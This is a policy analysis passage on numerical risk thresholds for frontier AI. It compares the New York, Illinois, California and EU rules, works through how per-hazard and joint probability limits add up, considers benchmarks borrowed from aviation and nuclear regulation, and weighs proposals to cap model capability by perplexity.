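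New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum reported that the bill, as proposed in 2025, required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, a narrower standard of liability than California's. Lawyers do not usually attach a number to that phrase. But if "probable" meant more likely than not, and a court considered each harm separately, none of four independent harms with a 40% chance each would meet the standard, even though the chance of at least one occurring would be 87%.

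*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days for incident reports. Illinois's similar law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

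These duties to publish, report and submit to audits can make it harder for a developer to ignore its own limits, but they do not set a maximum probability of harm. An auditor who checks each of the developer's thresholds separately will approve a model that is just inside all of them.

### One model with four risks

Suppose a company accepts up to a 1% chance of catastrophe from each of the EU code's four named risks, and its new model meets all four limits at 0.9% each. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 3.55%. Depending on how the risks overlap, it could be anywhere from 0.9% to 3.6%. Suppose also that most people would consider a combined chance above 2% excessive.

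| Text | How it treats the total | Result for this model |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | A company may set a threshold for it | Passes, unless the company has done so |
| EU code | The company must find the overall risk acceptable | Depends on the company's own test |
| California's SB 53 | Defines one event with several causes | No probability limit to break |
| New York and Illinois laws | Duties to publish, report or undergo audits | Those duties set no probability limit |

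California's definition would cover only part of the total, because manipulation is not on its list. If the other three risks all meet its conditions and are independent, their combined probability is about 2.7%. A developer could publish that figure without exceeding any limit in the definition.

Measure 4.1 of the EU code requires the company to justify any claim that the overall risk is acceptable because each separate risk is. By the union bound, four limits of 1% guarantee only that the total is at most 4%, so this argument works only if the company is willing to defend a total of 4%. If it accepts no more than 2% in total, an equal split allows 0.5% for each risk, and the model fails on all four. The model could still pass if the company estimated the total directly and showed that the risks overlap enough to keep it within 2%.

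A safety margin might stop this model by chance. With a margin of one fifth, the company would accept at most 0.8% for each risk, so the model would fail. But a model at 0.79% on each would pass, even though its total risk would be about 3.1% if the risks are independent.

In practice the company's tiers would probably describe capabilities, so nobody could do this arithmetic. But before releasing a model, a signatory must normally send the AI Office a report with a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable and the conditions under which that justification would fail. An official could then ask how the company got from four separate judgements to one about the overall risk. Regulators are therefore more likely to catch an excessive total under the EU code than under the other texts, but the Office would need to press the question, and it has no number of its own to compare the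 answer with.

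## Proposals for a numerical limit on AI risk

Several groups of researchers want regulators or companies to set a numerical limit on AI risk, which the EU's AI Office lacks. They disagree about how much should depend on such limits while estimates of AI risk are so poor.

### Turning a tolerated risk into a working rule

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. A company would first state the highest probability of a given harm it will accept. It would then map the steps by which a model's abilities could lead to that harm, estimate the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit without further safeguards, and set the capability threshold there. Staff would then mostly test abilities, because those tests are more reliable than risk estimates.

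This would fix a weakness in the companies' current frameworks, whose thresholds for different dangers may correspond to very different risks. Suppose a company's threshold for biology allows a 0.5% chance of a million deaths, while its threshold for cyberattacks allows a 0.01% chance of the same number. The company could probably save more lives by moving effort from cyberattacks to biology, but it can't see this until it expresses both risks in the same units.

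Koessler and colleagues do not want a risk estimate to settle any decision by itself. Exceeding the limit might instead oblige the company to notify its board or regulator, or to run more tests. They also worry that a limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. As one remedy, they suggest having different assessors estimate the probability of each stage of a biological attack, such as acquiring the agent or releasing it. This helps only partly, because the probabilities are multiplied together. If five assessors each lower their estimate by 20%, the final estimate falls by about two thirds.

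*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) would make the limit more binding. A developer states its risk tolerance and translates it into pairs of measurable indicators, one for the danger and one for the safeguards. In the paper's fictional example, if a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, the developer must reach a particular level of security to keep the chance of more than $500 million in damage below 1% a year. If it can't, it must pause development. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that linking test scores to risks this way is still difficult.

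They also describe the tolerance as a risk budget, which a developer can divide among the capabilities it wants to improve. A company that cares most about coding could give the largest share to the risk of cyberattacks, which would be an unequal Bonferroni allocation.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), by Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, proposes a larger role for regulators. Developers would model the routes to harm, independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the results with preset limits before certifying a system for use. Touzet and colleagues leave the level of those limits to policymakers, except for harms they consider so severe that the probability must be zero. For these, they argue, developers should have to prove that the harm cannot happen.

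Touzet and colleagues point out that other industries demand guarantees as well as probabilities. Reactor designers, for example, must show that emergency cooling would work after a major pipe break even if the worst single failure happened at the same time. That guarantee covers only one chosen accident and core damage remains possible, so the NRC also limits the probability of core damage. They acknowledge that nobody can yet give comparable guarantees for advanced AI, so a strict limit of zero would rule out any system that might cause the harm in question.

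### Numbers with a harm and a period

Campos and colleagues give two figures that state both a harm and a period.

| Harm | Limit per year | Chance over ten years at the limit, if years are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Someone damages critical infrastructure with a language model's help | 10% | 65% |
| Economic damage above $500 million | 1% | 9.6% |

Both limits are illustrations that Campos and colleagues do not derive from a principle. The first looks very lax, though it may include minor damage. The second starts at $500 million, which is 0.5% of the $100 billion that the expert panel counted as a catastrophe. Neither is a limit on extinction or on millions of deaths.

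For those outcomes, a regulator would have to set a numerical limit some other way. Koessler and colleagues identify three methods used in other industries: looking at the risks people already accept in activities such as driving, copying existing limits, and weighing costs against benefits. Most regulators seem to have copied existing limits.

### If aircraft must meet one in a billion

A natural argument for copying limits from other industries is that if a catastrophic aircraft failure must have a probability below 10⁻⁹, a technology that might kill everyone should meet a limit at least as strict.

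The units do not match, however, because the aviation figure applies to one failure condition for one hour of flight. The fleet of 1,000 aircraft in the earlier example, with 100 failure conditions at the limit, would average 0.3 catastrophic failures a year. If each killed 200 people, that would be 60 expected deaths a year, which is far from negligible.

But the argument still has force after the units are converted. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so an extinction risk with the same 60 expected deaths a year would have an annual probability of 7.5 × 10⁻⁹. The slogan compares the wrong quantities, but its figure is near the right order of magnitude, at least for someone who wants AI to cause no more expected deaths than one type of airliner.

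Copying a different limit gives a very different answer. Koessler and colleagues report that many regulators allow an individual's risk of death to be one in a million a year. Extinction kills everyone, so each person's risk of dying from it equals its probability, and this rule would allow a one-in-a-million chance of extinction a year. They also cite a survey in which limits on accidents that kill 1,000 people ranged from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹ a year. The table scales these limits to extinction by keeping expected deaths the same.

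| Limit copied | Implied limit on extinction per year |
|---|---|
| One person's risk of death, 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| The airliner fleet above, 60 expected deaths | 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1,000 deaths, loosest limit in the survey | 1.25 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 1,000 deaths, strictest limit in the survey | 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

The largest figure is nearly a trillion times the smallest, so a proposal to follow other industries has to specify which industry and which rule. Limits also differ between countries for the same technology. Behrens and Özcan note in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that France's limit on reactor failure is ten times stricter than the American one.

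All four figures are nevertheless far below 1%, and nobody has any prospect of showing that an AI system meets them. AI developers have nothing like aircraft manufacturers' test and service records, so a limit of 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ would amount to a ban. That may be the right policy, but a regulator who wants a ban should defend it openly. A lack of evidence is also a poor reason to raise the limit, because being unable to measure the risk doesn't reduce it.

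### Weighing the benefits

The strictness of a limit should also depend on the technology's benefits. Behrens and Özcan reviewed nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, and found that governments commonly weigh a technology's benefits against its harms when deciding how much risk is acceptable. But Koessler and colleagues found few cases of systematic cost-benefit analysis. One exception is shipping, where regulators calculated aviation's benefit per death, measured by company revenue, and applied the same ratio to ships.

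Suppose aviation earns $1 trillion a year with 500 deaths, or $2 billion per death. At that ratio, an AI industry earning $500 billion a year would be allowed 250 expected deaths a year, equivalent to an annual extinction risk of about 3 × 10⁻⁸. Koessler and colleagues object that revenue leaves out many of AI's possible benefits, such as scientific discoveries.

Counting lives instead gives a much looser limit. If developing AI quickly would save ten million people whom slower development would not, the expected deaths balance at an extinction risk of

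10 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.125%.

This limit, an eighth of 1%, covers the whole decision rather than a single year. It is more than 10,000 times what the airliner comparison would allow over a decade. It gives no weight to future generations, and counting them would make it stricter. The ten million must be people who would die because of the delay, since a slower and safer programme would still deliver AI's other benefits later.

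Airline passengers also choose to fly and get the benefit themselves, whereas a person who never uses AI would still share the risk of extinction. Imposing that risk could therefore be unfair even if the total is favourable.

Many industries combine a ceiling on risk with a duty to reduce it to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Above the ceiling, no benefit justifies the activity. Below it, the operator must keep adding safeguards until the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Some regulators also set a lower level of risk, below which the duty ends.

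Suppose the limit is a 1% chance of a catastrophe that kills a million people, and a developer's risk is 0.9%. A $10 million safeguard would lower that risk to 0.6%, preventing 3,000 expected deaths at about $3,300 each. A risk budget would let the developer decline the safeguard because its risk is already under the limit, but ALARP, which requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", would oblige the developer to buy it.

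ALARP also avoids some of the difficulty of dividing a joint limit. The regulator compares each safeguard's cost with the expected harm it prevents, whichever hazard it addresses. The reductions that prevent the most expected harm for the money therefore come first, much as they do under the best shares in the testing example, and nobody has to set the shares beforehand. The weakness is that the regulator has to judge what is "reasonably" practicable. Behrens and Özcan report that Britain's nuclear regulator has to judge each facility individually. AI companies would probably argue that falling behind a rival should count as a cost, and if the regulator agreed, competition would weaken the duty for every developer at once.

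### Ten developers over ten years

A limit must also specify whose risk it covers and for how long. Suppose a regulator allows each of ten developers a 0.1% chance of catastrophe a year. Over ten years, the industry's total risk could reach 10%, or about 9.5% if the developers' risks are independent. To hold the industry to 1% over a decade, the regulator could allow each developer only 0.01% a year. If that were divided equally among five hazards, each would get 0.002% a year, or one in 50,000.

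A national regulator could divide this budget among the companies it licenses, but it could not bind foreign developers whose models endanger the same people. Even within one country, every principle for dividing the budget has a drawback. With equal shares, a company could double its allowance by splitting in two, and each new entrant would either shrink the others' shares or raise the total. Campos and colleagues propose that a developer consider expected benefits when dividing its own budget. Using that principle across an industry would favour the companies that claimed the largest benefits. The US launch committee considered limits that rose with a mission's capability but could not agree.

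The regulator could also auction the allowances. Developers that found risk hardest to reduce would bid the most, so the industry would stay within the total at the lowest cost. But a developer with optimistic risk estimates would need to buy fewer allowances, so the auction would reward the bias that worries Koessler and colleagues.

It is sometimes unclear which company a risk should be attributed to. Koessler and colleagues suggest, as a minimum, the "but-for" test from law, which attributes a harm to a model only if the harm would not have happened without it. In the earlier example of five interchangeable models, removing any one model would not have prevented the attack, so the test attributes it to no company. A regulator could assign each company a fifth of the risk, but that split would be a convention rather than a measurement.

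Delay causes a similar problem. Koessler and colleagues think a period of 12 months might suit companies' planning, but they point out that developing a biological weapon can take several years. If a group starts work with a model's help in 2027 and attacks in 2030, the attack would fall outside a limit on harm within 12 months of release. The regulator could instead count all the expected harm from a model in the year of its release, however late the harm occurs. That would include the attack but require much longer forecasts.

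### Small risks that nobody adds up

A company may leave dangers out of its assessment because each seems too unlikely to matter, but together they can add up to a significant risk. If it dismisses every risk below 0.05%, and there are 40 of them, they could total almost 2%, nearly twice a joint limit of 1%. Small risks can also accumulate through repeated decisions. Under the NRC's allowance for small plant changes, 100 changes that each add just under 10⁻⁶ to the risk of core damage could use up almost the whole core-damage limit if nobody tracked the total.

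In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that AI companies assume the risks their frameworks leave out are small enough to ignore. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about advanced AI, published the essay as its authors' own view. The essay examines five frameworks, the latest from March 2025. In one of them, Anthropic promised a strong case that it had not overlooked any threat posing substantial risk, but it made no commitments on highly persuasive AI because it did not yet understand the subject well enough.

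Collman and colleagues would accept that omission if Anthropic had shown that the risk was below some stated percentage, but they reject ignorance as a reason for it. They also want the case to cover all omitted threats together, as a joint limit would. That is much harder than showing that no single threat is substantial, which is closer to meeting per-hazard limits.

A regulator could reserve 0.1% for the 40 dismissed risks, but the cut-off for dismissing one would then fall from 0.05% to 0.0025%, and few experts could tell a 0.05% risk from a 0.0025% one. Also, if cautious assessors never write down less than 0.05%, anyone can push the total over the limit by thinking of more dangers. A regulator would probably do better to estimate the omitted risks as a group, for instance by checking how often serious accidents in other new technologies had causes that no one had listed.

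### Deciding without reliable estimates

These proposals assume that someone can put a probability on the hazards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains why that is hard. For loss of control, there is no relevant historical data. Other harms, such as human rights violations, are hard to quantify at all. A single score can hide how uncertain it is, and the methods other industries use to combine risks may not suit AI. The paper finds that developers often skip combining risks or do not explain how they do it, and says it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should be enough to reject a model.

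A single risk is unacceptable under a joint limit if it exceeds the whole limit, but the limit cannot be used to rule out an unacceptable risk to something it does not measure.

Koessler and colleagues add that the evidence is divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have intelligence about who might misuse them. Some institutions respond to such problems by refusing to use probabilities. According to Touzet and colleagues, the US Navy's submarine safety programme does not certify vessels based on probabilistic assessments, because nobody can verify them. Engineers must instead produce evidence such as tests of hull strength.

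The usual reply is that a company can't avoid having a risk tolerance. Suppose it expects a release to do as much good as saving 10,000 lives, and the only serious danger is a pandemic that would kill 10 million people. If it values lives saved and lives lost equally and goes ahead, it is acting as if the chance of the pandemic is below 0.1%. Koessler et al. and Campos et al. both argue that companies already make such choices implicitly.

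Collman and colleagues agree and go further. They distrust the companies' tests but still want a numerical estimate for every source of risk, including unknown ones, even if some estimates are guesses. They argue that companies should add these up and stop if the total exceeds the expected benefits. They predict that an honestly calculated total would be unacceptable, and suspect that this is why companies do not publish one.

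The reply is right that every release implies a tolerance, but it doesn't follow that anyone can tell whether the real risk is within it. In the example, writing down 0.1% would let outsiders challenge the company's reasoning and compare it with the company's other decisions. But the estimate would still not be good enough for a regulator to approve a model at 0.09% and reject another at 0.11%.

### Capping one measure of capability

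In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a limit that doesn't require estimating the probability of harm. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not pass the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet an agreed milestone. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports a similar call from OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman for safeguards before each step up in capability.

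OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and its models began solving open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be.

That ignorance is the best argument for his proposal. A cap on general ability limits a common cause of many hazards, including unlisted ones, and no one has to divide the cap among them. But a single cap can be too strict for some hazards and too loose for others. If biological risks became unacceptable at a loss of 0.74 and all others at 0.69, developers would have to either stop at 0.74 and give up the benefits of going further, or continue and rely on special safeguards for biology. The cap also doesn't account for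 how many developers reach it.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which calls loss an excellent research tool but describes drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss is measured only after pretraining, the first stage of training, so it misses what a model learns from reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. In an example the Rupture Brief takes from Kaplan's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss near 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A cap on loss alone would allow that whole increase. Kaplan warns that such a cap would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous.

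Kaplan also objects that each company measures loss on its own private code, so the results are not comparable. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that loss per token also depends on how a model splits text into fragments, called tokens. Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100. If one splits the passage into 125 tokens and the other into 143, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.70. The second would appear to have reached Pachocki's danger zone although it is no better at prediction.

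Dividing by the number of characters would solve the token problem, and testing every model on the same text would make the scores comparable. The text would have to stay secret, because a model that had trained on it would score too well. An outside evaluator could hold it. The Rupture Brief reports that Kaplan's post, unlike OpenAI's two essays, discusses outside checks. Even then, developers would know only which models had reached 0.70, and someone would still have to estimate the probability of catastrophe at each score to choose 0.70 over 0.72 on the basis of risk.
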